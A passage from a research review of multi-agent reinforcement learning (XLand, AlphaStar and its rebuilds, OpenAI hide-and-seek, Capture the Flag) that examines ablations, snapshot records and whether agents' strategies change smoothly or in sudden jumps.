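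During training, the program evaluated agents on a validation set whose co-players and reference scores changed with each generation. In the example, a new agent that earns 600 would reduce the old agent's normalised score from 75% to 50%, even though the old agent plays as before. For the published results, the team used a separate test set of 1,678 world-game pairs with the same seven co-players throughout, so scores are comparable across generations. These scores can exceed 100% because the reference agents come from earlier work and do not include the agents being tested.

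### The record and the change of objective

| Test result | End of generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| 50th percentile | 79% | 112% |

The three rows show improvement at different times. Almost all of the gain in participation came in the first two generations. The remaining gap was even smaller than it looks, because a few percent of the test tasks are impossible even for people, such as those that require making the opponent pick something up. Generation 5 participated in all the others. The 10th percentile, however, improved mostly after generation 2.

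Much of that later improvement follows from a change in what the agents were learning to do. In the first two generations, the team used an objective it calls self reward-play. If r_t is the ordinary reward at step t, either 0 or 1, the agent received

|r_t − r_{t−1}|

Under self reward-play, an agent earned a point for meeting its goal, another for undoing that success, another for meeting the goal again, and so on. This was meant to encourage exploration. An agent cannot observe its own reward, so under the ordinary objective it risks losing reward whenever it disturbs the world, whereas self reward-play rewards it for doing so.

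An agent trained this way may know how to meet a goal but keep abandoning it. Suppose it reaches a purple sphere at step 100, then picks it up and drops it every ten steps, holding it for 400 of the remaining 800 steps. If it kept hold of the sphere, its ordinary reward would double to 800 without any new skill, but its participation would be the same.

At generation 3, the team switched to the ordinary reward. It also began using normalised scores instead of participation to decide which agents to copy within the population and which to use as the next teacher. Stooke and colleagues report that the new agents quickly passed the old percentile scores, and they attribute this to the new objective. Because the engineers caused this jump in the published measure of strength, it is not evidence that self-play or open-ended training produces sudden progress by itself.

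Generations 3 to 5 all used the ordinary reward and are more informative. The paper doesn't describe a long plateau followed by a sudden climb in their test scores. But each generation started with new networks, a day of imitation and another co-player, so only changes within a generation could count as spontaneous. Progress seems to have been slow late in generation 5. DeepMind's summary gives 94% participation and a median of 110% after 152 billion steps. If the paper's slightly higher figures come from the end of the 200 billion steps, the last quarter of training added one or two points.

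The agents' behaviour changed more visibly than that. In hide and seek, generation 4's final agent stood still once the other player came into view, while generation 5's kept following. In a task where a sphere must stay off the floor at the bottom of a slope, generation 4's agent lifted it and let it drop, earning reward only while it fell. Generation 5's agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode. These strategies are clearly different, but the two agents are a whole generation apart, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly the strategy changed.

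### Thirteen snapshots of the final generation

To follow changes within generation 5, the team saved 13 snapshots and had each one play itself and every other snapshot in three games. The snapshots had not trained against each other.

In hide and seek, each pairing of snapshots played in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking, with no sign of forgetting. To see which role was improving, the team calculated a Nash mixture of snapshots for each role. At first the best hider was always the newest snapshot, while the best seeker was still the first. Then the hiders' mixture stopped changing and the seekers' shifted to later snapshots. The role that was improving switched like this several times.

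The snapshots never met during training, and hide and seek was not among the training games, so the alternating progress in the chart did not come from each side adapting to the other's latest trick, although it looks like such an arms race. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the relevant skills in other games, such as ones where it had to see another player who was busy with a different goal. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, by contrast, the two sides did train against each other. Alternating progress is therefore weak evidence of an arms race unless the training record shows that the two sides met. As in AlphaStar's league, the Nash mixture also does not show how large each advance was.

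The second game tested whether agents avoid conflict. One player could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, and the other needed the yellow one on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the first player's only reason to choose purple was to stay out of the other's way. When snapshots played copies of themselves, later ones avoided conflict more often but earned about the same reward. Their strategy shifted without a gain in strength, like that of the invented agent that switched from attacking early to investing. Early snapshots, which did not avoid conflict, earned less and less against later ones.

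All of these games used the same world and colours. A growing preference for purple spheres would produce a similar curve, and repeating the games with the colours swapped would help to rule that out.

The third was a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and both lose if both try to dominate. Later snapshots cooperated more when playing copies of themselves and dominated more when playing early snapshots. Stooke and colleagues suggest this is because cooperation requires two capable players.

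The game's design supports a still simpler reading. A player cooperates by earning reward while the other player looks at a yellow pyramid, and dominates by earning reward while only the player itself looks at it. If a weak partner never looks at the pyramid, only the dominating options can earn reward. The stronger agent would then appear to dominate even if its attitude to others had not changed. DeepMind says that intentions are hard to establish in these games and that the behaviours often look accidental, although they occur consistently.

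Thirteen snapshots are few for a run of this length. They are 10 billion steps apart (about 56 hours of training, or 11 million episodes) and cover about 130 billion of the 200 billion steps. AlphaStar, by comparison, saved snapshots of its main agents every 11 hours. A rise that looks gradual across XLand's 13 snapshots might consist of several abrupt changes, each complete within a day.

Agents like these can learn faster than that. In one hand-made task, the agent had to lead a co-player that was following it onto a particular floor. The final agent failed at first but succeeded consistently after 100 million steps of practice on that task alone. This took about 30 minutes and was 1% of the training between two snapshots. Across a range of hand-made tasks, the same amount of practice raised the average reward from 39% to 77% of the maximum. A single skill would usually take longer in normal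 training, where an agent divides its time among many tasks, but a lot could still change between neighbouring snapshots.

### Tool use and experimentation in single episodes

The best-known behaviours from XLand are not dated to any point in training. In one episode, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor. No ramp led there, which never happened in the training worlds. The agent searched, then began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with its gadget and walked up it to the pyramid.

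In another episode, the agent faced the puzzle with the purple, yellow and black cubes. It pushed them together, looked at them, rearranged them and looked again. After about 50 seconds it reached an arrangement that met the goal and stopped moving the cubes. The agent receives no signal when it succeeds, so it must have recognised the right arrangement by sight.

These episodes show what the final agent could do at least once, but not when it first became able to do so or how often a thrown slab happens to land as a ramp. Stooke and colleagues suggest that throwing objects may be a general habit when the agent has no better plan. The agent failed at tasks that required several ramps in a row, which is consistent with a skill that depends partly on luck. DeepMind charted scores on a hand-made tool-use level after 1, 38 and 152 billion steps, but three points are too few to establish when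 the agent discovered ramp-building, and it could also have scored by reaching the goal in another way.

Researchers could find out by running each saved snapshot thousands of times in the same world and counting the episodes with a ramp. If the rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 to one in 100, tool use had been growing steadily long before anyone noticed it. A jump from none to half of all episodes between two snapshots would be a real strategy shift.

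### Scale and adaptation in later agents

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor called AdA, trained in a new version of XLand with added rules that may be hidden from the player. For example, two objects might vanish when they touch and leave a third in their place. AdA plays several short trials of the same task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can work out the rules and then use them.

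AdA's score improved with more trials in over 80% of the test tasks, while its network's weights stayed fixed. In one task, it tried different pairs of objects in the first trials, found the pair that worked and then went straight for that pair. An observer would see its strategy change completely within a minute or two, but the training that made this possible took about five weeks, including a week for AdA's teacher. Comparing snapshots of the network would reveal strategy shifts that occurred during training, but not those that occurred during play.

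Bauer and colleagues also compared seven network sizes, from 6 million to 265 million parameters in the main part of the network. Plotted against size on logarithmic axes, the gap between an agent's score and full marks followed a roughly straight line. This means that every tenfold increase in size multiplies the gap by about the same factor. If one increase cuts it from 40% to 20%, the next cuts it to 10%. Longer memory had a similar effect, and a pool of 25 billion tasks produced better agents than a pool of 200 million.

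These smooth trends held only under certain conditions:

| What changed | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|
| Same number of training steps | Better scores up to the largest size |
| Same total computing | Best scores at 57 million parameters, then a decline |
| All tasks in one empty room | Scores fell beyond 42 million parameters |
| No teacher at the start | The 265-million network did much worse than a 23-million one |

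In the last row, with a small teacher for the first 4 billion steps, the largest network clearly beat the small one. Someone forecasting from only the results without a teacher might have concluded that larger networks were useless here, and then been surprised by a sudden gain when the training method changed.

Teaching helped even when student and teacher were the same size. The student did much better than the teacher would have done with the same total experience, possibly because a fresh network avoids poor habits from early training. A third generation gained less than the second. Teaching a fresh network may also explain some of the progress between XLand's original generations, where generation 5 overtook a copy of generation 4 that the team had kept running.

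These results don't rule out jumps during training. A size trend compares different agents' scores after a fixed amount of training, and each score is a median over 1,000 tasks. Five runs with different random seeds ended within a few points of one another, so chance had little effect on the final score, but all five could have jumped at different times before then. AdA also provides little evidence about opponents. Its main version trained alone, and its two-player version had only solo and fully cooperative tasks, so neither faced an opponent trying to exploit it.

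DeepMind's later agents rely more on knowledge from outside the game. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model and trained mostly on recordings of people playing commercial 3D games. The agent can then teach itself new skills in unfamiliar environments, including worlds generated by a separate model, Genie 3, while one model sets its tasks and another scores its attempts. The team calls SIMA 2 a "step-change" because it succeeds about twice as often as its predecessor. But the predecessor didn't use Gemini, so this comparison between two differently built systems doesn't show whether either one improved smoothly during training.

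## Experiments that removed or changed parts of the training

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system, train it again and compare the results. This can isolate the effect of the opponents better than comparing the three projects with each other. DeepMind ran ablations on AlphaStar and XLand, and other teams have since rebuilt AlphaStar's league with different exploiters.

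### AlphaStar with and without exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues ran their ablations on only one map, with only Protoss against Protoss games, for 10 billion training steps. At AlphaStar's usual speed, that takes about 56 hours, or 5% of the 44-day run. By default, only main agents trained, and they split their games equally between self-play and prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP).

The team rated the agents in 11,000 games per set-up against a fixed panel. The panel contained the held-out agents with hand-picked strategies, plus the full league's first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters for Protoss.

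| League | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The two kinds of exploiter together raised the rating by 284 points. An agent with that lead wins 67% of its games under the rating formula with base e, and 84% under the chess formula, which uses base 10. With 11,000 games, the sampling error of a rating is about 8 points, so luck in the test games cannot explain the gain. Luck in training might explain some of it, because the chart gives one rating per league and no spread across repeated runs.

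The test may favour the larger leagues in two ways. More than a third of the panel were league exploiters, so main agents that had trained against league exploiters already had practice against that kind of opponent. Each exploiter is also an extra learner. If the step limit applied to each learner separately, the full league used several times as much computation as the main agents alone, and the extra computation may account for some of its advantage.

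The test also covers only the first few rounds of exploiters finding weaknesses and main agents fixing them. Under the usual saving rules, a main exploiter that never reached its 70% target would finish two attempts in 56 hours. Exploiters probably succeed more often early in training, when the main agents are weaker. In the 44-day run, the main exploiters' ratings fell over time, so they may have contributed much less in the sixth week than in the first.

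### Comparing whole leagues

Relative population performance compares two leagues instead of two agents. Every agent in league A plays every agent in league B, which gives a table of win rates, P. Each league then chooses the Nash mixture of its own agents, the one that does best when the other league also chooses well. If p_i is the share that A gives to its agent i, and q_j is the share that B gives to its agent j, then A's relative population performance is

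Σ p_i · P_ij · q_j

This is simply A's expected win rate when both sides choose their mixtures well. Equally good leagues get 50% each.

In the invented game of attackers, defenders and investors, suppose A has an attacker and a defender, while B has an attacker and an investor. The best A can do is send its attacker two thirds of the time, which wins 67% of games whichever agent B sends. If B adds a defender, A's best possible result drops to 33% and B's rises from 33% to 67%. B's existing agents are no better than before, but B now has an agent that beats A's attacker.

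Adding an agent can never lower a league's score on this measure, because the mixture can exclude the new agent. A league with exploiters therefore has a built-in advantage. The rise from 6% to 62% shows that the full league's members together covered many more strategies, but a person plays against only one agent in a match. The rise in the main agents' own rating is better evidence that exploiters helped them. The chart also does not show which league was the opponent, so the order of the percentages is more informative than their exact size.

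### Self-play learns fast and forgets

Another set of runs used only main agents and changed how they chose opponents.

| Opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against own past |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

For the last column, Vinyals and colleagues took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training. Pure self-play scored 46%, which means that the agent typically lost more often than it won against at least one older version.

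An agent that chooses its opponents equally from all its past versions wastes many games on ones it beats almost every time. PFSP wastes fewer games, which may explain why it finished 130 points ahead of choosing equally, but it still finished 246 points behind self-play. Self-play agents learned faster but forgot some of what they had learned.

The half-and-half mixture avoided this trade-off. Its rating was 21 points above that of pure self-play, which could be noise, but its lowest win rate against its past versions was 71%, compared with 46% for pure self-play. It had therefore forgotten much less.

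Losing to an older version is one expected sign that the best response has flipped, so these runs weakly suggest that pure self-play caused more such flips. But an average over the whole run cannot show whether an agent lost a skill suddenly or gradually. Plotting the same results for each snapshot could show which happened.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) also found that agents learn fastest on a small training budget when they play against their current policy. Patwa trained agents for a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Each agent trained on 320,000 games with one of three kinds of opponent: its current self, a pool including up to 20 of its past versions, or a fixed rule-based player called Smart. The table gives the win rates of the agents trained by policy gradient. An average player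 would win 25% of games.

| Training opponents | Against random play | Against a simple rule | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Pool with past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that had trained only against Smart did worst, even against Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, while playing old versions uses up games on mistakes that the learner no longer makes.

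However, the gap between the current self and the pool is weak evidence. With 1,000 test games per result, the standard error of a difference is about two percentage points, and each result comes from a single training run. The current self also ranked above the pool with a second learning algorithm, by somewhat larger margins. The amount of training data is a simpler explanation for the gap than stale opponents. When the current policy controls all four seats, the algorithm learns from the decisions made in every seat, but it does not learn from the decisions of past versions or of Smart. Current self-play therefore supplies up to four times as much training data from the same number of games.

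Patwa tested the agents only against rule-based players, so the study could not have detected forgetting. In AlphaStar's ablations, pure self-play also looked almost as good as the mixture until the agents played against earlier versions of themselves.

### Human strategies made more difference than exploiters

The ablations of human data had the largest effects on AlphaStar's rating.

| Use of human data | Rating |
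|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for drifting from that network | 1,400 |
| With human build orders to follow as well | 1,540 |

After 10 billion training steps without human data, AlphaStar was still rated far below the game's built-in "very easy" bot, which has a rating of 418 on this scale.

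Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network, with no limit on how far it could then change, added only 84 points to what imitation alone had achieved. Penalising drift from that network added another 380, and the build orders added 140. These gains fit the earlier explanation that the two aids keep neglected strategies in use.

Together, these two aids added 520 points, compared with 284 for the exploiters. Rating points at different levels are not quite comparable, but it seems clear that the aids had the larger effect. The league tests began from the 1,540-point set-up, so the exploiters also benefited from these aids. The published ablations do not include a league of exploiters without human data, so they cannot show whether exploiters could have discovered the strategies themselves.

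Of the agents tested, the 149-point agent's later progress would be the most informative about sudden strategy shifts. It had to find its strategies from scratch with a reward only for winning, and theory predicts that such an agent will stay on a long plateau, possibly followed by a steep climb. The experiment stopped after at most 56 hours, too early to show whether a climb would have come. Human data is not always necessary, since OpenAI Five started from random play and learned with the help of small intermediate rewards.

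Some changes unrelated to the choice of opponents also affected AlphaStar's performance. Removing the limit on how fast it could act lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agent then learned fine control of its units at the expense of varied strategies. In a test against fixed opponents, the agent's average win rate rose from 22% to 82% when the part of the network that predicts the result could see the opponent's information during training. A sudden change in a training record could therefore have causes other than a new opponent.

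### XLand without its training aids

DeepMind's ablations of XLand changed the tasks, the reward and the network, but not the choice of opponents. In the experiment on early training, agents started from scratch with a varied pool of co-players. With the full method, they earned some reward in 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Stooke and colleagues then removed three aids, one after another:

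- the selection of tasks of suitable difficulty
- a setting that makes the agent value only the time until its next change of reward
- self reward-play itself, the objective that pays the agent for repeatedly meeting and undoing its goal

Participation fell substantially, and with all three gone the agents learned nothing useful.

A later experiment resembled the third generation, with a teacher for the first 4 billion of 20 billion steps. The team again removed parts cumulatively, so each row of the table also lacks the parts named in the rows above it. The scores are 10th percentiles, which reflect how well an agent does on its weaker tasks.

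| Version | Reported reduction | Share of the full score left |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | | 100% |
| No population-based training | about 20% | 80% |
| No goal-attention network | about 30% | 56% |
| No task selection | about 65% | 20% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that each reduction is relative to the version in the row above. The three reductions add up to 115%, so they cannot all be shares of the full score.

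On that reading, removing task selection cost 36 points out of the original 100, against 24 for the goal-attention network and 20 for population-based training. Task selection still comes out as the most important part, but by less than the figure of 65% suggests. (The goal-attention network estimates the reward that each way of meeting a goal would bring, so the agent can pursue the most promising one.)

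The order of removal also affects the result. After the team replaced population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings, the thresholds for task selection could no longer adapt in the same way. Removing task selection first might have produced a larger or smaller drop.

Unlike most of AlphaStar's ablations, these come with curves for all of training. But each curve follows the median agent in a population. If eight agents each made a sudden advance at a different time, the median could still rise fairly smoothly. The curves are better evidence of how much each aid helped than of whether individual agents learned in jumps.

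### Rebuilding the league on a smaller budget

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt AlphaStar's league at the Chinese company Tencent and found that exploiters do not automatically produce variety. Their system generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. They first copied the original design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. The main agent kept improving, but in several repetitions it settled within days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling Rush or the Roach Push, and the league as a whole built few kinds of unit.

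The problem seems to have been that the exploiters had too little time. One attempt as long as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days. In shorter attempts, exploiters that restarted from the imitation network could hardly catch up with a main agent that never restarted, and they fell further behind as training went on.

Han and colleagues therefore gave the exploiters specialised starting points by training six versions of the imitation network further, each on replays that featured a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. They also let exploiters continue from promising earlier exploiters. In week-long comparisons with the same total computing, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units, buildings and upgrades. The whole league's relative population performance was only slightly higher than the copy's, but the main agents' own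 score rose clearly, so the more varied opponents had made them more robust. Because the starting points and the rules for continuing changed together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

The same project produced the most direct report of exploiters making training less smooth. In one version, each new exploiter continued from whichever past exploiter did best against the main agent. When the attempts were too short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies joined the league in quick succession, and Han and colleagues observed a "sharp change" in the main agent's value, which is the network's estimate of how well it will do. This estimate could change sharply without any change in skill, as the win rate did in the PFSP example when a hard opponent arrived.

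To fix this, the team continued from exploiters that won only 20% to 50% of their games against the main agent. According to Han and colleagues, the main agent's training was stable because these opponents were beatable. How exploiters affect smoothness may therefore depend on how strong and how similar they are when they join. The paper describes the sharp change in one sentence and does not plot it.

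In the project's final 57-day run, ratings rose faster after the engineers added a penalty, 42 days in, that kept each agent close to its own previous snapshot during the first four minutes of a game. A week-long comparison also showed a large benefit from this penalty, so it is a likelier explanation for the speed-up than a discovery by an exploiter.

### Telling exploiters what to try

Huang and colleagues, another Tencent team, controlled the exploiters' search for strategies more directly. Their copy of AlphaStar's exploiters became less effective as training went on, and they assigned exploiters strategies from a set of 193 human build orders. An exploiter keeps its strategy until its next reset. In half of the resets, the program picks a strategy that the main agent carries out inaccurately. In 30%, it picks one that the main agent wins with and starts the exploiter as a copy of the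 main agent, so that the exploiter can focus on refining that strategy. In the remaining 20%, the exploiter searches freely, as AlphaStar's did.

To help with neglected strategies, the new method rewards an exploiter for each correct item in the build order up to its first mistake, and pushes it towards the item it missed. Huang and colleagues tested this on six such strategies for 400 million steps, about ten hours of training. Exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never got the last item right, while those trained with the new method got it right in 50% to 80% of the games in which they had built everything before it correctly. Rewarding partial success removed the kind of barrier that can produce a long plateau.

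The better-directed exploiters also produced stronger main agents. In five-day runs with equal computing, assigning the exploiters random strategies made the main agent more robust than letting them search freely, and choosing the strategies based on the main agent's record made it more robust still. The team then compared its complete system, ROA-Star, with its copy of AlphaStar after ten days by having each main agent play every agent from both leagues.

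| Main agent's win rate | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average opponent | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The improvement was three times as large against the hardest opponent as against the average one. The copy's main agent won most of its games but almost none against at least one opponent. The exploiters account for only part of the improvement. ROA-Star predicts the opponent's strategy and rewards scouting, and these additions also helped when tested separately in the five-day runs.

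Huang and colleagues plotted ratings during training, with a new snapshot of the main agent about every five hours, so their runs come closer than most to showing how the agent improved over time. But they compared different kinds of exploiter, not leagues with and without exploiters, and each curve comes from one run.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, did repeat their runs. They worked with For Honor, a fighting game from the publisher Ubisoft, and trained each league for 24 hours with three different random seeds. Their exploiter uses the main agent's own judgement against it. At each step, it receives

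R − αγ · max Q

where R is the ordinary reward, Q is the main agent's estimate of how well each of its possible next moves will turn out, and α is a small weight, 0.01 in this game. The discount γ is just below 1, and the extra term disappears when the duel ends. The exploiter thus earns more for leaving the main agent in positions that the main agent itself rates as bad, and doesn't have to wait until the end of a duel to learn which moves were useful.

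The team counted an exploiter as successful when it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. The new method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of the three runs. Adding a reward for landing hits, or a penalty for taking them, produced 9 in the best runs, and rewarding only wins produced fewer. In a longer session of just over 100 hours, the new method produced 16. If the early pace was similar to that of the shorter runs, about two thirds of the 16 came in the first day, so weaknesses became much harder to find after that.

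The best main agent trained with the new exploiters beat the best agents from the other three leagues in 66% to 80% of duels. A main agent's strength seems to depend on what it learns from the exploiters as well as on how many there are. The league whose exploiters were penalised for taking hits produced a larger number of successful exploiters than the league with the plain win-or-lose reward, but its main agent lost 67% of its duels against the plain league's main agent.

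A badly chosen opponent can prevent a change of strategy. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, trained populations of football teams with different rewards to encourage different styles. When they put the game's built-in opponent in the starting population, every team ended up with the same style, whatever its reward. The players all charged forward, which worked because the built-in opponent was weak and kept getting caught offside. Later teams inherited this strategy and made only small improvements, because a team that changed its style could lose much of its success against the built-in opponent.

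### The missing experiment

Together, the ablations give good reason to think that exploiters make main agents stronger and harder to exploit, provided the exploiters are good enough to find real weaknesses. They provide much less evidence about whether agents improve steadily or in sudden jumps, because most give only one number per set-up at the end of training, and both paths can lead to the same rating.

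Exploiters could plausibly make sudden strategy shifts either more or less likely. A strong exploiter can dominate the main agent's match schedule and force it to change rapidly. But regular exploiters may expose weaknesses while they are still small, so the main agent makes many minor corrections instead of a major one later.

To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to train the same system many times with exploiters and many times without, and measure it often. The runs without exploiters should have the same number of learners, perhaps with extra main agents in place of the exploiters, so that differences in computing don't affect the comparison. The test opponents should come from a separate run and stay the same throughout.

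The AlphaStar team could have run tests on this scale. Rating the main agent every hour of a 56-hour ablation, with 11,000 games per rating, would have taken about 12 million test games for ten runs with exploiters and ten without. Vinyals and colleagues used about 20 million for the ablations they did run. The main agent in the basic set-up gained roughly 11 points an hour on average, and the sampling error of the difference between two successive ratings would also have been about 11 points, so a jump of 60 points within an hour would have stood out. The training would have taken more compute than the test games.

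The analysis would have to treat each run separately, because averaging can hide jumps. If ten runs each jump by 100 points, but on ten different days, their average rises by a steady 10 points a day. A better statistic than the average is the share of a run's total gain that comes from its fastest 5% of hours. This share is 5% in a perfectly steady run and far higher in one dominated by jumps. Measurement noise also raises the share, so both groups need the same number of test games.

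To detect changes of strategy, the team would also need to record what the agents build and which snapshots beat which. The For Honor league would be a good place to start because it needs little compute. Bairamian and colleagues ran the game on one machine, trained the agents with two graphics processors, and finished a full run in a day. They already had three seeds for each kind of exploiter, but no runs without an exploiter.

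## Smaller experiments that recorded strategies stage by stage

A 44-day run with almost 900 players is too expensive to repeat many times, and its play is hard to sort into strategies. In a small game, researchers can repeat training with different random seeds, count an easily recognised behaviour, such as dragging a ramp, and identify when in training it changes. A few teams have done this, and their records show strategy shifts more clearly than those of the three large projects.

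### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and a random layout of walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

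A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward. At every later step, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive a penalty for straying too far from the play area, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The agents learned by self-play, and all used the same policy network.

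| Stage | Side that changed | Episodes of training | Wait since the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | |
| Building forts from locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million | 25 million |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | Seekers | 100 million | 75 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | 110 million | 10 million |
| "Surfing" on boxes | Seekers | 380 million | 270 million |
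| Locking every box first | Hiders | After 380 million | |

Surfing exploits a quirk of the simulation, which lets an agent push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground. A seeker drags a box to one of the ramps that the hiders have locked at the edge of the play area and uses the ramp to climb onto the box. It can then grab the box, ride it to the fort and jump in.

The dates are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their standard set-up needed 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the ramp defence. At that speed, the 10 million episodes between the use of ramps and the defence against them take less than three hours. AlphaStar saved its main agents about every 11 hours, and XLand's 13 snapshots are 56 hours apart, so a similar exchange of attack and defence in either project could have begun and ended between two snapshots.

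### What the reward would have missed

To follow the stages, the team tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, separately for the preparation phase and the main phase. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked far more boxes during preparation. When seekers learned to use ramps, ramp movement rose in the main phase. Surfing produced only a slight rise in box movement. These measurements have the same weakness as AlphaStar's record of army units, since a completely new strategy may use the same objects about as much as an old one did.

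Reward alone would have been a poor guide to changes in strategy because it depends on both sides. A rising hider reward may mean better hiders or worse seekers, and a flat one may mean that both are improving equally. In the last stage, the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to do it. As a hypothetical example, teams of one, two and three hiders might be equally common. If the new defence raised the share of time that three-hider teams stayed hidden from 20% to 80%, while surfing lowered it from 60% to 30% for the smaller teams, the average would stay at 47% despite the large shift in strategy.

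A score can also stay flat while agents get close to success. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of agents that won 0% of its StarCraft battles. A recording showed that the team was already doing most things right, as it gained a clear advantage in numbers before losing to a single remaining enemy. After more training on the same battle, it won about 80%.

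Baker and colleagues also tested whether each new stage made the agents more capable in general by training the network from every stage further on five separate tasks. On a task that required locking a box and returning to the starting point, networks from later stages did steadily better, with a gain of 20% from the first stage to the last. On counting hidden objects, the first-stage network was the best, and later ones lost that ability. On building tasks, networks from the first stage, before any use of tools, did about as well as the rest. The most striking changes in strategy therefore did not bring a matching rise in general skill at handling objects, at least none that helped in further training.

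### How the set-up changed the timing

Each update of the standard network used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Cutting the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes needed to reach the ramp defence, though training took more hours. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. Someone who had tried only those two sizes might have concluded that this game does not lead to ramp defence.

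The team ran the main experiment with three random seeds. It plotted each run separately but listed only one set of dates, so the published numbers do not show how much the timing varied. The average curve can also make an abrupt switch look gradual.

Other changes removed stages altogether:

- With random walls, agents went through all six stages even when the teams had one player each and the number and shape of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, mixed team sizes led to four stages and one-player teams to two.
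- During training, the part of the network that predicts future reward normally sees the whole world. When it saw only what the agent could see, agents with the same computing budget never got past the use of ramps.

More variety probably helps because some random layouts make a discovery easy, for instance by placing a ramp next to where the hiders tend to build. OpenAI used the same idea when it randomised Roshan's health in Dota 2.

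A variant with food shows how sharply the training needed to learn a strategy can depend on its difficulty. The hiders also earned reward for eating food that kept reappearing at random places inside a central square, as long as no seeker could see them. To be safe wherever the food appeared, they had to build a fort around the whole square. When the square was one sixth as wide as the play area, they learned this in 15 billion samples. At one fifth, which is 20% wider, they needed 45 billion. At one quarter, a further 25% wider, the strategy seems to have become unreachable, and the hiders gave up on the food and built a small fort for themselves.

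### Capture the Flag: a steady rating and changing habits

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents also changed their behavior during training, but in a less orderly way. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map is new in every game, and the agents see only the pixels on the screen.

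Each agent played about 450,000 games with teammates and opponents of similar strength. It had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. As in XLand, population-based training replaced worse agents with copies of better ones. Here it also changed the copies' internal rewards.

To identify the agents' behaviors, the researchers cut recorded games into two-second clips and described each moment by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a teammate was visible. A program sorted the clips into 32 groups without predefined categories, and the team counted how often each group occurred at different points in training. The agents played the same fixed bots in every recording, so changes in their behavior were not just reactions to new opponents.

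| What the team measured | Course over 450,000 games |
|---|---|
| Rating | Steady rise |
| Knowledge of the game, read from the network's memory | First its own base, then the enemy base and flag, later tagging and teammates |
| Waiting in the enemy base for the flag to return | Appears early |
| Following a teammate | Very common midway, then mostly disappears |
| Defending the home base | Becomes common again towards the end |

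*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later account for general readers, shows the agents' rating passing that of average human players at around 100,000 games and that of strong players at around 180,000. The rating rose steadily while following a teammate became more common and then less common, so the strategy shifted without a visible jump in strength. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that agents stopped following each other because they had learned to divide the work better.

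Home defence probably returned for a different reason. During training, the agents' internal penalty for an enemy capture and their reward for tagging both doubled. Population training had in effect changed the agents' goals, as XLand's engineers did by hand at generation 3. The timing is also much less precise than in hide-and-seek, because "midway" in a run of this length may cover 100,000 games.

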